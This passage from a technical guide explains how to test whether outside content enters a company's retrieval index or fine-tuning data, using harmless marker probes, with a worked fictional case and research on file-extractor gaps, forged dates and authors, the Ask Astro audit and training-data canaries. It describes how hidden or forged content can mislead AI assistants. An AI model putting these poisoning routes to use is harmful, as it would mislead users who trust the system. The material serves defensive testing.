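Chunking can separate the trigger phrase from the marker. With the 400-token overlap that OpenAI's search service uses by default, a passage of up to 400 tokens always fits entirely in at least one chunk. Without overlap, a system that cuts text every 256 tokens will split a 30-token sentence in about 11% of positions and a 200-token passage in about 78%. Even a short forum post can be split, because the crawler may save a whole discussion as one document and cut it anywhere. The bread bin post therefore has the product name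 and colour code in one sentence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confundo* that tests that ignore chunking can give people a "false sense of security" about their systems.

Text normalisation, which converts text to a standard form, can also alter a marker. It may change capitals to lowercase, replace unusual characters or remove invisible ones. Guo and Wei's version strips zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and replaces many lookalike characters, while a separate sanitising step removes hidden text from web pages. A marker should therefore be plain, visible text that doesn't depend on capitals. It is also best to leave out hyphens, since some keyword indexes treat a hyphenated code as several words. Brindlecote's privacy software, which removes personal details from tickets and chats, could mistake a marker made only of digits for a phone number.

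Each probe needs its own wording, because duplicate removal can discard text that testers submit several times to improve their chances. Cui and colleagues describe a common filter that treats two documents as duplicates when they share a run of 50 words or tokens. If it removed copied probes, their disappearance would only show that the duplicate filter works.

Text extractors can drop whole parts of a file. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten widely used extractors that pull text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files for AI systems. Li put a different marker string in each place where such a file can hold text, ran the extractors and searched their output for the strings. Li then compared the results with what a person sees when opening the file normally. In 19 kinds of place, at least one extractor read text that the person would not see, and in another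 12, at least one missed text that the person would see.

PowerPoint extractors mostly err by including text that a viewer would not see. One of them picked up nine kinds of it, including speaker notes, hidden slides and the descriptions attached to images. Word extractors mostly miss visible text, and two of them dropped six kinds, among them headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. These features are common in real files. In Li's sample of 2,229, 56% of the Word documents had footers and 71% of the presentations had speaker notes.

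Extractors can also change text they do read. Li entered 1,000,000 in a spreadsheet cell with a format that displays it as $1,000, and six of seven extractors returned the larger number. On a test slide with four text boxes, four of five extractors returned the boxes out of reading order. All six Word extractors joined a word that the file stored in two pieces, so a marker should survive if Word splits it internally during editing.

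Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with files that exploited these differences, and the files misled them in 64% of 400 trials. To find the cause, Li gave three models the extracted text directly. All three answered wrongly every time, but correctly every time when the text came from a clean version of the file. How a file enters a product can matter more than the model. The files misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company, in 24%. A probe that survives one product's parser may therefore fail in another's.

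The trigger phrase and the marker are safest together in one paragraph of the document's main body. In a spreadsheet, the marker should be text instead of a formatted number. Before the test, anyone with full access can repeat Li's method on a small scale by running one harmless file through the route's own parser, with different markers in the file's body, footer, text boxes and notes. At Brindlecote, a marker that gets through in a presentation's speaker notes would also reveal a gap in any future approval rule, because an editor who viewed only the slides would approve the file without seeing all the text that reaches the index.

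## Running the test against a retrieval index

With the probes and withheld markers in the register, the tester can run the test in six steps:

1. Ask about every trigger phrase before submitting anything.
2. Submit the probes through the real route.
3. Wait for a full indexing cycle.
4. Look for the markers in the store.
5. Search as a second user.
6. Ask the assistant.

In the first round, the tester uses five of the ten probes that Brindlecote allows on each index route and keeps the rest for follow-up checks. The outside platform that hosts the parts feed has now consented, so the round covers all six index routes with thirty probes in total. The probes go into the second index, which only test accounts can search. The tester also queries thirty withheld markers, five from each route's batch, in the same way.

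### Starting at the real entrance

The first round of questions gives a baseline. If the assistant already gives a colour code for the Dravelmoor bread bin, the tester has to find out why before going on. The tester also searches for a document that is certainly in the index, because a broken search tool would miss the probes even if they were there.

Caches can spoil the comparison. AppSec Labs warn that a cache that looks up answers by the question alone will serve one user's answer to another. In an ingestion test, such a cache could repeat the baseline answer ("we have no product of that name") after the probe has arrived, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the route was closed. Clearing the cache between rounds avoids this. If that is impossible, the tester can prepare two wordings of each question and use the second after submitting the probe.

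The tester then submits the probes through the form, editor or email address that an outsider would use. Several popular testing tools skip this step. By default, *raginject*, an open-source tool that checks whether a RAG system follows instructions hidden in documents, passes a planted document straight to the model as if a search had returned it. Its other mode writes the document into the real store, runs the system's own search and deletes the document afterwards. This tests retrieval, but both modes bypass the upload page, the crawler and any admission check, so neither shows whether an outsider could have added the document.

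A comparison on the tool's page, dated October 2026, covers four alternatives. Garak sends the planted text to the model in a single prompt. Promptfoo generates poisoned documents and leaves the user to ingest them. A tester could therefore use the real ingestion route, but the documents are attacks and can't serve as harmless probes. PyRIT and Giskard have no built-in way to plant documents in a real store.

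The way *raginject* reports its results is worth copying, however. In the example on its page, the search returned 19 of 52 planted documents, and the model followed the instructions in 11 of those. The model never received the other 33, so the tool counts them as errors and leaves them out of the score. Reporting only that 11 of 52 attacks worked could make readers think the model had resisted the other 41.

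### Waiting, then looking in the store

The wait depends on the route, and on Brindlecote's forum it can last a week. Even then, a distributed vector database may not make new vectors searchable at once, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. To tell whether the cycle has finished, the tester can look for an ordinary document created after the probe. If Tuesday's real tickets are in the index and Monday's probe is not, the tester has waited long enough.

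A tester with full access then searches the stored text for the exact marker, because a search by meaning could miss it. For each match, the tester records the chunk's ID, text, indexing time and any metadata, such as author, date and permissions. The tester also checks that the trigger phrase and the marker are in the same chunk. If the marker is missing, the ingestion log may show whether the route rejected the document, failed to process it or never received it.

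### Searching as a second user

The next step is to search for the trigger phrase from the second account. Search software ranks documents by how well they match a question, and permission to read them is a separate matter. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for a safe search as

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit },

where D is the collection, q the query, u the user, θ a minimum relevance score and P the access policy. Leaving out the second half has drastic effects. They built a shared index of 300 documents for three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) and sent 300 queries from one department for another's documents. Without the permission check, 98–100% of the queries returned text from the wrong department. With it, none did.

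Such a check can also hide a probe that the second user is allowed to see. Some stores filter by permission only after picking the closest matches, so other people's documents can fill the list before the filter removes them. In one such store, Arceo and Narsing found that the share of relevant documents appearing in the top five results was 100% with 100 chunks in the index and 0.2% with 50,000. A tester who gets no result should therefore check how the store filters before concluding that an access rule blocked the probe.

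If the second account should not be able to see the probe, the tester tries to reach it both by searching and by requesting the chunk directly by its ID. A direct request can expose the probe even when a search does not. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent could fetch a record from another group of agents if it had the record's ID, although the access rules should have stopped it. The developers fixed this the next day, and none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

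One query can also miss an intermittent leak. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated realistic bugs in permission filters and found that 0.2% of 1,000 queries returned another customer's data. If each query independently had that chance of leaking, a tester would need about 1,500 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. Five clean probes can therefore rule out a missing filter, but not a rare bug in an existing one.

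According to OWASP AI Exchange, a search that returns forbidden text has failed even if the model does not use it, because the data has already crossed the boundary.

### Asking the assistant last

A missing answer does not show where a probe stopped, but checking the store and the search first narrows it down:

| In the store? | In the second user's results? | In the answer? | Likely explanation |
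|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The route did not admit the probe, or processing destroyed it |
| Yes | No | No | The chunk ranked too low, or a permission filter removed it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model received the chunk but did not repeat the marker |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The probe reached all four stages |
| No | No | Yes | The answer came from elsewhere, such as a cache, a second index or the conversation itself |

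Ranking failures are common enough to matter. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) examined why a RAG system gave poor answers to questions about a large set of research papers. The system missed evidence that was in the index because the questions identified a paper by a cue of two or three words, and the paragraph with the answer often didn't mention the paper. Adding the paper's title to each paragraph in the index greatly improved the retrieval of evidence, with no change to the model or to the text it received.

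The tester asks each question in a new conversation, with the model and settings that customers get. The question must not contain the marker, since the assistant could repeat it from there. OWASP AI Exchange recommends running tests several times because a model's answers vary. Brindlecote's tester asks every question three times and counts a marker as repeated if the exact code appears in at least two answers. Setting this rule in advance, and applying it to the withheld markers too, prevents the tester from interpreting unclear results generously.

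### Brindlecote's results

| Route | Accepted | Stored | Retrieved for a second user | Repeated in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload page | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Support tickets | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Staff wiki | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared drive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Product forum | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Parts feed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withheld markers (30) | none submitted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each ticket came from an outside email address and asked about an invented product. Support agents replied to all five and closed them, and the nightly read added them to the index. The second user was a test account on the staff version of the assistant, since only staff are supposed to see tickets. Four tickets ranked among the ten chunks the assistant takes from a search, and the fifth ranked fourteenth, behind real tickets about similar products. The assistant repeated the codes from three of the four tickets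 it retrieved. The other ticket included the agent's reply that Brindlecote doesn't sell the product, and the assistant based its answer on that reply. A customer account could not retrieve any of the tickets by search or by ID.

A forum member reported one probe as spam, and a moderator removed it before Sunday's crawl. On the parts feed, the import program rejected all five entries because their part numbers were not in the company's product database. Nobody had mentioned this check in the interviews for the inventory. It is a real control, but it may only stop invented products. A supplier could still attach a false statement to a genuine part number, and a harmless probe cannot test that.

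### Fisher's exact test

Three of the five ticket probes appeared in answers, against none of the thirty withheld markers:

| | Repeated | Not repeated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted as tickets | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Withheld | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 3 | 32 | 35 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if submission made no difference. In that case, the three hits could have fallen on any three of the 35 markers with equal probability. There are

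C(35, 3) = (35 × 34 × 33) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 6,545

ways to choose three markers from 35, and C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose all three from the five submitted ones. The probability is therefore

p = 10 ÷ 6,545 ≈ 0.0015,

or about one in 650. The other possible splits are much more likely:

| Hits among the five submitted markers | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,060 | 62.0% |
| 1 | 2,175 | 33.2% |
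| 2 | 300 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.15% |

The test suits small samples because it counts every possibility, whereas many common tests use approximations that need larger samples. It relies on the submitted markers having been chosen at random. If the tester had chosen the five most memorable products, the three hits would no longer be equally likely to fall on any marker. Pooling the withheld markers from all six routes also assumes that they are comparable, which is reasonable here because every question asks for the same kind of code. The larger pool strengthens the result a great deal, since the same three hits would give 10 ÷ 120, or about 0.08, with only the five withheld ticket markers for comparison.

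The figure of 0.0015 is the probability of such a result if submitting a ticket has no effect, not the probability that the ticket route is closed. Asking each question more often would not lower it, because even with thirty answers the sample would still be only five probes.

Testing several routes makes it more likely that at least one will produce a false positive. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of routes, which gives about 0.008 for six. The ticket result is well below this threshold, but the forum's two hits have a p-value of 10 ÷ 595, or about 0.017, which is above it. Brindlecote's tester still has stronger evidence for the forum, because four of its random codes are in the store, which chance can't plausibly explain. Fisher's test is most useful to a tester who sees only the assistant's answers, or whose markers are invented facts that a model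 might guess.

### Forged dates and authors

Where a route admits probes, the next step is to test whether the submitter can make a document look more important than it is. Many stores keep a title, author, date and source with each chunk. Some of these fields come from the source system, but the sender controls those taken from the submitted file. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to forge such fields and see whether the system trusts the document more. AppSec Labs also checks whether a field supplied at ingestion can widen a document's reach, for example by marking it as suitable for all customers.

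A forged field can affect the ranking if the system embeds it with the text. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested embedding metadata with the text of company filings to the US financial regulator, and found that it consistently improved retrieval. The company name and year helped most to tell similar passages apart, and section titles helped only a little.

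Dates can also affect how a language model re-sorts search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models sort 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added false publication dates, giving the lowest-ranked passage the date 1 January 2025 and dating each passage above it one year earlier than the one below. In the second sort, all seven models favoured newer dates, and one passage moved 95 places. The average date of the top ten passages moved forward by up to 4.8 years. The effect was smaller in larger models, but all seven are now old, so its size may differ in current systems.

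The evidence on source fields is weaker. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, added several kinds of fields to retrieved facts without telling the models how to use them. Validity dates raised scores by 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, for questions about who held a position in a given year. Adding the source address, extraction date and number of verifications changed scores by less than 0.05 on the three question sets where they measured it. The fields were genuine, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats forged ones, but the larger effect of validity dates suggests testing those first.

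Brindlecote's tester runs this check on the upload page because its software copies the author and date from a PDF's properties. Two short PDFs, one dated 2019 and the other 2026, give different colour codes for the same invented product. The tester asks for the code, swaps the dates, uploads the files again and repeats the question, then does the same with a second pair. In all four comparisons, the assistant gives the code from the file with the later date. If dates had no effect and the assistant chose between the codes at random, this would still happen one time in 16, so the result is a reason to check the settings but isn't yet firm. The tester then confirms the effect using the prompt log, which shows that the software puts each file's date above its text.

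The tester fills in the author field with an invented name, "Brindlecote Colour Desk", and never uses a real employee's name. The invented name does not visibly change the answers.

### Deleting the source

The last follow-up check is whether deleting a document at its source removes the copy in the index. This requires two separate operations, notifying the store of the deletion and removing the copy from it.

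Deleting a record by its ID usually removes it from search results. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested five vector stores with 18 records and three random set-ups each, for 270 trials in total. In each trial, they confirmed that a query returned the record as the top result, deleted the record by its ID, and then repeated the query, after waiting two to five seconds on stores that delete with a delay. The deleted record never appeared in the top 40 results.

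Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record leaves a trace in the search results around it. In 53 of 54 comparisons, deleting the target changed the top five results more than deleting a similar record from outside the top five. This is weak evidence of a trace, because deleting one of the top five always brings in a replacement, while deleting a record further down may leave the top five unchanged.

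There is better evidence that deleted data can survive on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered deleted vectors from the raw index files of three implementations of a common type of vector search. Such implementations typically only mark a record as deleted. Nobody could reach the recovered vectors through the normal search interface. This hardly matters for a harmless probe, but the tester should write that searches no longer return the document, not that the system has erased it.

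At Brindlecote, the first operation fails. The tester deletes all five tickets and waits for two nightly reads, but the tickets' chunks stay in the index and the staff assistant still repeats three of the codes. The connector adds new tickets but doesn't check whether old ones still exist. The data team removes the chunks by hand, and no one probes the ticket route in the live index until the connector can handle deletions.

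### The Ask Astro audit

Trail of Bits found the same gap in Ask Astro, an open-source chatbot it audited in 2024. Ask Astro answers technical questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, and about the products the company Astronomer builds around it. The code also served as a model for other developers, so systems built on it could have the same weaknesses.

The index combined official sources with sources that anyone could write to. The official ones included the documentation for Airflow and for Astronomer's tools, and Astronomer's blog. The index also held documentation from two OpenLineage repositories. The sources open to the public were Airflow's GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads about Airflow, and the source code of components that users had submitted to Astronomer's registry. A scheduled job downloaded everything and stored it in a Weaviate vector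 database. The system skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or below, but otherwise treated community posts as being as authoritative as the official documentation.

Trail of Bits reported four findings:

| Finding | Severity | Outcome in the audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted source material stays in the index | High | No repair reported |
| Comments can imitate whole issue threads | Low | Repaired |
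| A flaw in the database client can expose another collection | Medium | Repaired in the client |
| A question can make the rewriting step produce excessive output | Low | Advice to limit usage |

The first finding did not depend on a programming error. An attacker could use several false accounts to post a convincing discussion shortly before the scheduled download and delete it soon afterwards. Forum moderators would find nothing to remove, but the chatbot would keep using its copy. Trail of Bits attributed the gap mainly to the project being a demonstration, whose developers would understandably not build the moderation most companies need.

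The second finding concerned how the software prepared GitHub discussions. It joined each problem report and its comments into one block of text, with labels for details such as the author and date. One bug in the clean-up step let a later commenter remove earlier comments from the stored copy. Another let a comment look like a separate discussion with a false author. The GitHub page still showed who had posted the comment, but the text the model received did not. A false author defeats the common precaution of giving more weight to statements from the vendor's staff. The developers fixed the problem in the Ask Astro code.

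The other two findings had less to do with what enters the index. The database flaw gave read access but not write access, and it could reveal private documents only if a company kept them in the same database as the public chatbot's documents. The flaw in how the system rewrites questions could run up costs but could not produce false answers.

Trail of Bits advised developers to pass every deletion and update on to the vector database promptly. It also warned that even a database that matches its live sources needs ongoing human review, because forum moderators may not share the chatbot developer's goals. A probe test could have found the deletion gap without access to the code, but finding the forged threads would probably have required reading the code or deliberately testing the author field.

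### Testing a whole collection from outside

All of these checks use individual documents that the tester wrote for the purpose. An outsider may instead want to know whether a company's RAG system has taken in an existing collection, such as a newspaper's archive. *WARD* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this that needs only the system's answers.

Before publishing, the owner has a language model rephrase every document with a statistical watermark. At each step, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but the text contains more green tokens than it should. The owner later asks the RAG system one question about each document and counts the green tokens in all the answers together. If T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the green share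 of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T).

Jovanović and colleagues set γ at 0.25 and required a score of at least 4, which chance alone would produce about three times in 100,000. Suppose 100 answers contain 400 tokens each. About 10,000 of the 40,000 tokens should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 87. The owner needs roughly 350 more green tokens than expected, so a green share of 25.9% across all the answers is enough, though it would not be convincing in any single answer.

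In the main experiments, the owner had 200 documents in a collection of 800 or 3,000. Ward gave the right answer in every run, across three models and two sets of instructions, one of which told the model not to reveal its sources. Rival methods did well when each fact appeared in only one document but became unreliable when four articles covered the same events, because the system could answer from somebody else's article. These experiments assumed a perfect search. With a real search that found the right article for 93.6% of questions, Ward still made no mistakes.

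Ward's main drawback is that it needs many documents, up to 80 for perfect accuracy in the harder setting. Its signal also weakens if the system took in only part of the collection. Asking four questions about each document cut the number of documents needed to about a quarter. By contrast, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, could often tell with five questions whether a single document was present. Kwok and colleagues say that paraphrasing can disrupt watermarks like Ward's. Using invented facts, they detected the collection in 80–86% of attempts with two questions and in at least 99% with six.

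Planted facts need a careful comparison, though. *Who Stole Your Data?* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined a watermark with extra facts chosen to resemble the real content of each document. The test counted 88% of the system's answers as matches when it had the marked documents, and 53% when it had only unmarked ones. Without withheld markers for comparison, a tester could easily take the 53% as proof that the system had the marked documents.

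Ward gives one result for a whole collection, so it can't show which document got in or by which route. It also needs far more documents than Brindlecote's tester submits, and the tester gets clearer evidence from a single random colour code.

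## Running the test against a fine-tuning set

Searching the fine-tuning data before training begins gives the strongest evidence and takes the least effort. Testing the trained model instead could mean waiting months for the company to train it, whereas a retrieval index can be tested in a week or two. The model's answers can also be a poor guide to its training data.

### Searching the frozen training data

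The tester submits probes through the same route as user content, waits until the data team has frozen the set for the next training run, and searches it for the exact markers. The search takes very little effort, and no model learns a marker.

At Brindlecote, the tester conducts the 40 permitted chats, each about a different invented product, and gives every answer a thumbs-up. Another 40 conversations, with withheld markers, stay in the register. The tester did not rate any answers during the index test, because a thumbs-up on an answer about a forum probe could have carried the forum's marker into the chat logs and made it hard to tell the two routes apart.

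The data team has to freeze the set because a search can't cover examples that arrive later. The team therefore computes a checksum, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. After removing the probes, the team computes a new checksum to verify that the training run uses the cleaned file.

The size of a fine-tuning set rarely makes it hard to search. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched about nine trillion bytes of an open model's training data for passages of 40 words or more that also appeared in their test documents. Searching Brindlecote's 4,000 chats takes seconds. The file format can cause more trouble, since some teams compress their training text or convert it to token numbers, which the tester has to decode before searching.

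| Point in the pipeline | Intact markers found |
|---|---|
| Conversation logs | 40 of 40 |
| Monthly exports, after filtering | 36 of 40 |
| Frozen sample for training | 3 of 40 |
| Withheld markers, anywhere | 0 of 40 |

The privacy filter masked two codes that contained several digits in a row, and the duplicate filter removed two chats that resembled others. The two chats with masked codes are still in the exports, where the tester finds them by their invented product names, so it helps to search for names as well as codes. Annotators had read none of the three chats in the frozen sample. For each match, the tester notes whether the code is in the customer's message, the assistant's answer or both, because this affects whether a model would learn it.

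### Allowing for random sampling

Only three markers reached the frozen sample because Brindlecote draws one chat in ten. If a company selects a share s of its submissions at random, the probability that at least one of n probes appears in the final set is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Suppose a larger company selects 2%. Each probe then has a 98% chance of being left out, and the chance that all 50 probes are left out is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%. The tester has only a 64% chance of seeing at least one. With 150 probes, that chance rises to 95%.

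| Share selected | Chance of at least one match with 50 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |

Brindlecote's 36 surviving probes had a 98% chance of producing at least one match, and the expected number was 3.6.

The formula assumes that the company draws each chat separately. If it draws customer accounts and takes all their chats, 50 probes from one account count as a single draw. Selection may also depend on content. For example, a team that prefers long conversations will pick short probes less often than average.

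Finding no probes in the final set is therefore weak evidence that a route is closed. In the 2% example, all 50 probes would be missing more than a third of the time even if the company checked nothing. Searching the exports from before the draw avoids this problem, because every probe that got through the filters should still be there.

### Ranking a marker against withheld ones

An outside tester can usually query only the finished model. Methods that need only query access also suit the separate copy that Brindlecote might train with the probes left in.

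The simplest test is to ask the model for the code, but training on a code can influence a model without ever making it produce that code. A more sensitive test uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token at each step, which some services report. Multiplying the probabilities of a code's tokens gives the probability of the whole code. The tester can write the beginning of a sentence about the colour code of the Dravelmoor bread bin, then compare how probable the model finds the submitted code and each of 99 withheld codes as the continuation.

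If the submitted code comes first among the 100, the p-value is 0.01. The tester chose at random which code to submit. If no training data contained that code, the choice had no effect on the model, so the submitted code had a 1 in 100 chance of coming first.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, prove the general rule that if there are N candidates and the tester counts any of the top k places as a match, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. For any fixed model, at most k candidates are in the top k places, so a randomly chosen candidate is one of them with probability at most k/N. The proof holds regardless of the model's size, training data or training method.

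Withheld codes take little effort to add, and using 999 of them lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.001. More probes help too. If the tester ranks ten probes, each against its own 99 withheld codes, at least one would come first by luck about 10% of the time, but two or more would do so only 0.4% of the time.

Researchers often report such ranks as exposure, a measure that Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use in *Unmasking the Secret Code*:

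exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so the highest possible exposure is log₂(10,000), or about 13.29. Exposure falls by one each time the rank doubles.

| Rank among 10,000 | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
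| 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

A code that the model was never trained on typically has an exposure of about 1. Even if a code has the maximum exposure, the model may not produce it when prompted for it, because the most probable of 10,000 codes may still be less probable than some other reply.

Brindlecote has 2⁶⁰ possible colour codes, too many to rank, but comparing a code with a random sample of the others is enough. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues used codes with 2⁴³ possible values and compared each with 19,999 others. A code that ranks first among those 20,000 has an exposure of 14.29 and a p-value of 1 in 20,000.

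### Why ordinary membership inference is not proof

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a given text. People usually apply it to text that was not chosen at random, such as a novel or a news article, and treat an unusually high probability assigned to the text as a sign that the model was trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such results cannot prove that a company trained on someone's text. To make a convincing accusation, the owner has to know how often a model that never trained on the article would give an equally suspicious result. Finding out would mean retraining the model without the article, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining.

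Testers often use articles published after the model was trained as examples known to be outside its training data. These articles mention new people and events, though, so the model may assign them a lower probability for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this difference, but this only works for that short period, and the company may have copied the website long before then.

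An owner could also compare the published version with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text affects what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, encyclopaedia entries and fan pages use the name.

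Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. They repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. They then compared the new model with the original, which was trained on the same data without these documents. The new model assigned higher probability even to scientific papers that neither model had seen, by 0.042 per token on a logarithmic scale, because it had trained on other papers. Training on a paper itself added only 0.023. When they compared groups of 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

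Random markers avoid these problems because the tester knows every other marker they could have submitted and how likely each one was. Zhang and colleagues require that the tester choose the marker uniformly at random, independently of the model's training, and that publishing it not influence other text in the training data. If a forum member quoted the bread bin's colour code in another post, a model could learn the code there even if the company had excluded the original post.

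Where no random choice was made in advance, careful statistics can still reduce the risk of false accusations. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) split each document into chunks, because only a few passages may show signs of training, and combine the evidence into one score. They compare this score with the scores of documents known to be outside the training data. A second test compares the scores of a whole collection with the scores of those outside documents, which can reveal weak evidence spread over many documents even when no single document would pass a strict threshold. A third procedure lists the suspicious documents and limits the expected share of false accusations on the list.

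The method needs token probabilities, a few documents known to be in or out of the training data and, for fine-tuning, access to the original model. Its guarantees hold only if the suspected documents and those known to be outside the training data are interchangeable, except for any training on them. Withheld markers meet this condition by design, but the condition is hard to establish for ordinary documents.

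Fine-tuned models can give membership inference a stronger signal. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a detection rate of 66.3% at a 1% false-positive rate for GPT-2, a small, old model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. An earlier method reached 17.5%. However, the researchers knew which text they had used for training, and an outsider can't assume the same false-positive rate for another company's model.

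### How many copies earlier studies needed

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so they could recognise copies. Two studies from 2024 applied the idea to language models, and both had to repeat the invented text many times.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added the same random string to many documents and compared its probability with those of random strings they had not inserted. They also tested the idea on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, by looking for hashes (random-looking codes that software computes from files) in its training data. They could reliably detect a hash that occurred at least 90 times. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, gave very strong results after only 12 occurrences.

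In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted sequences of 25, 50 and 100 tokens in books that were part of the training data for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They could not detect sequences repeated 100 times. For 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was 0.75, which means a randomly chosen planted sequence had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen sequence the model never saw. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

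That model trained on three trillion tokens, far more than a typical fine-tuning set. Banaei and colleagues studied the shorter final stage of OLMo 2's main training and needed fewer copies to detect a document. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 14% that appeared twice, 41% that appeared four times and 79% that appeared eight times. These figures are favourable because the study used a comparison model that differed only in the inserted documents, which no outsider has.

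A group of documents is much easier to detect than a single one. With the same comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the data. The traces also fade during training, and documents inserted near the beginning of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Later training to follow instructions left 89% of the average effect in place.

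The style of the planted text also affects the result. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 12 billion parameters on company emails and up to 30 copies each of 3,000 planted texts, keeping another 3,000 texts back for comparison. A language model wrote some of the texts with its randomness turned up, which made them odd but still like language. These were easier to detect than strings of random tokens, which gave weak results with fewer than 30 copies. This suggests that a random code, though ideal for searching the data, may be a poor choice for finding traces in a model.

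### Secrets in fine-tuning examples

Schwarzschild and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, in which each training example pairs an input with the answer the model should learn to produce. They put a random code in the answer of each planted example, or canary, and varied whether the input also contained the code. After training, they hid the code from the input and measured the code's exposure.

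| Task and model | Code visible in the training input | Code hidden from the training input |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' questions, GPT-OSS-20B | Below 1.2 after 64 copies | 13.29, the maximum, by 16 copies |
| Typing a code from a screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 copies | 14.29, the maximum, after 4 copies |

The figures are medians. When the input shows the code, the model can answer correctly by copying it, so there is little need to memorise it. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed the copying by putting a different code in the input. The bank model copied the new code every time, and the screenshot model did so 91.2% of the time. When the input hides the code, the model must memorise it to answer correctly. Inputs that showed the code in an encoded form, such as binary, generally gave results in between.

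This is a serious problem for anyone who tests rated chats through the finished model. The tester writes only the customer's side of the conversation, so the assistant can mention the colour code only if the tester has already typed it. All 40 of Brindlecote's probes are therefore of the visible kind. If the company trains only on the assistant's answers, it could train a model on all 40 without the model showing any sign of it.

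A likely exception is when the assistant takes the code from a retrieved document. If the company later trains on the question and answer but leaves out the document, the code is no longer in the input, so the model has to memorise it. The study did not test this, but its results suggest that a false statement in a retrieval index could affect a model more strongly than the same statement typed into a chat.

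The number of copies also matters. In an email-rewriting task, hidden codes with eight copies had a median exposure of about 4, or roughly 600th place among 10,000, and codes with 16 copies often ranked first. The effect of timing depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. The next table gives the median rank of codes that appeared eight times in the bank task.

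| Position of the eight copies in training | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | about 780th | about 23rd |
| Middle fifth | about 23rd | about 35th |
| Last fifth | 1st | about 4,000th |

Later copies left a much stronger trace when the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell during training, late copies had so little effect that the codes were hard to distinguish from codes the model had never seen. A tester who doesn't know the learning rate schedule can't predict which probes will be easiest to detect.

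Other canaries in the training data can also change a canary's test result. In the bank task, codes with four copies had a median rank of about 970th when every canary had four copies, but first when the data also included canaries with more copies. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem in image models, where similar canaries in one training run can make each other harder to detect. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that several random strings in the same data hardly affected each other. Because the direction of the effect is hard to predict, a tester who compares two training runs should use the same set of probes in both and make the probes as different from one another as possible.

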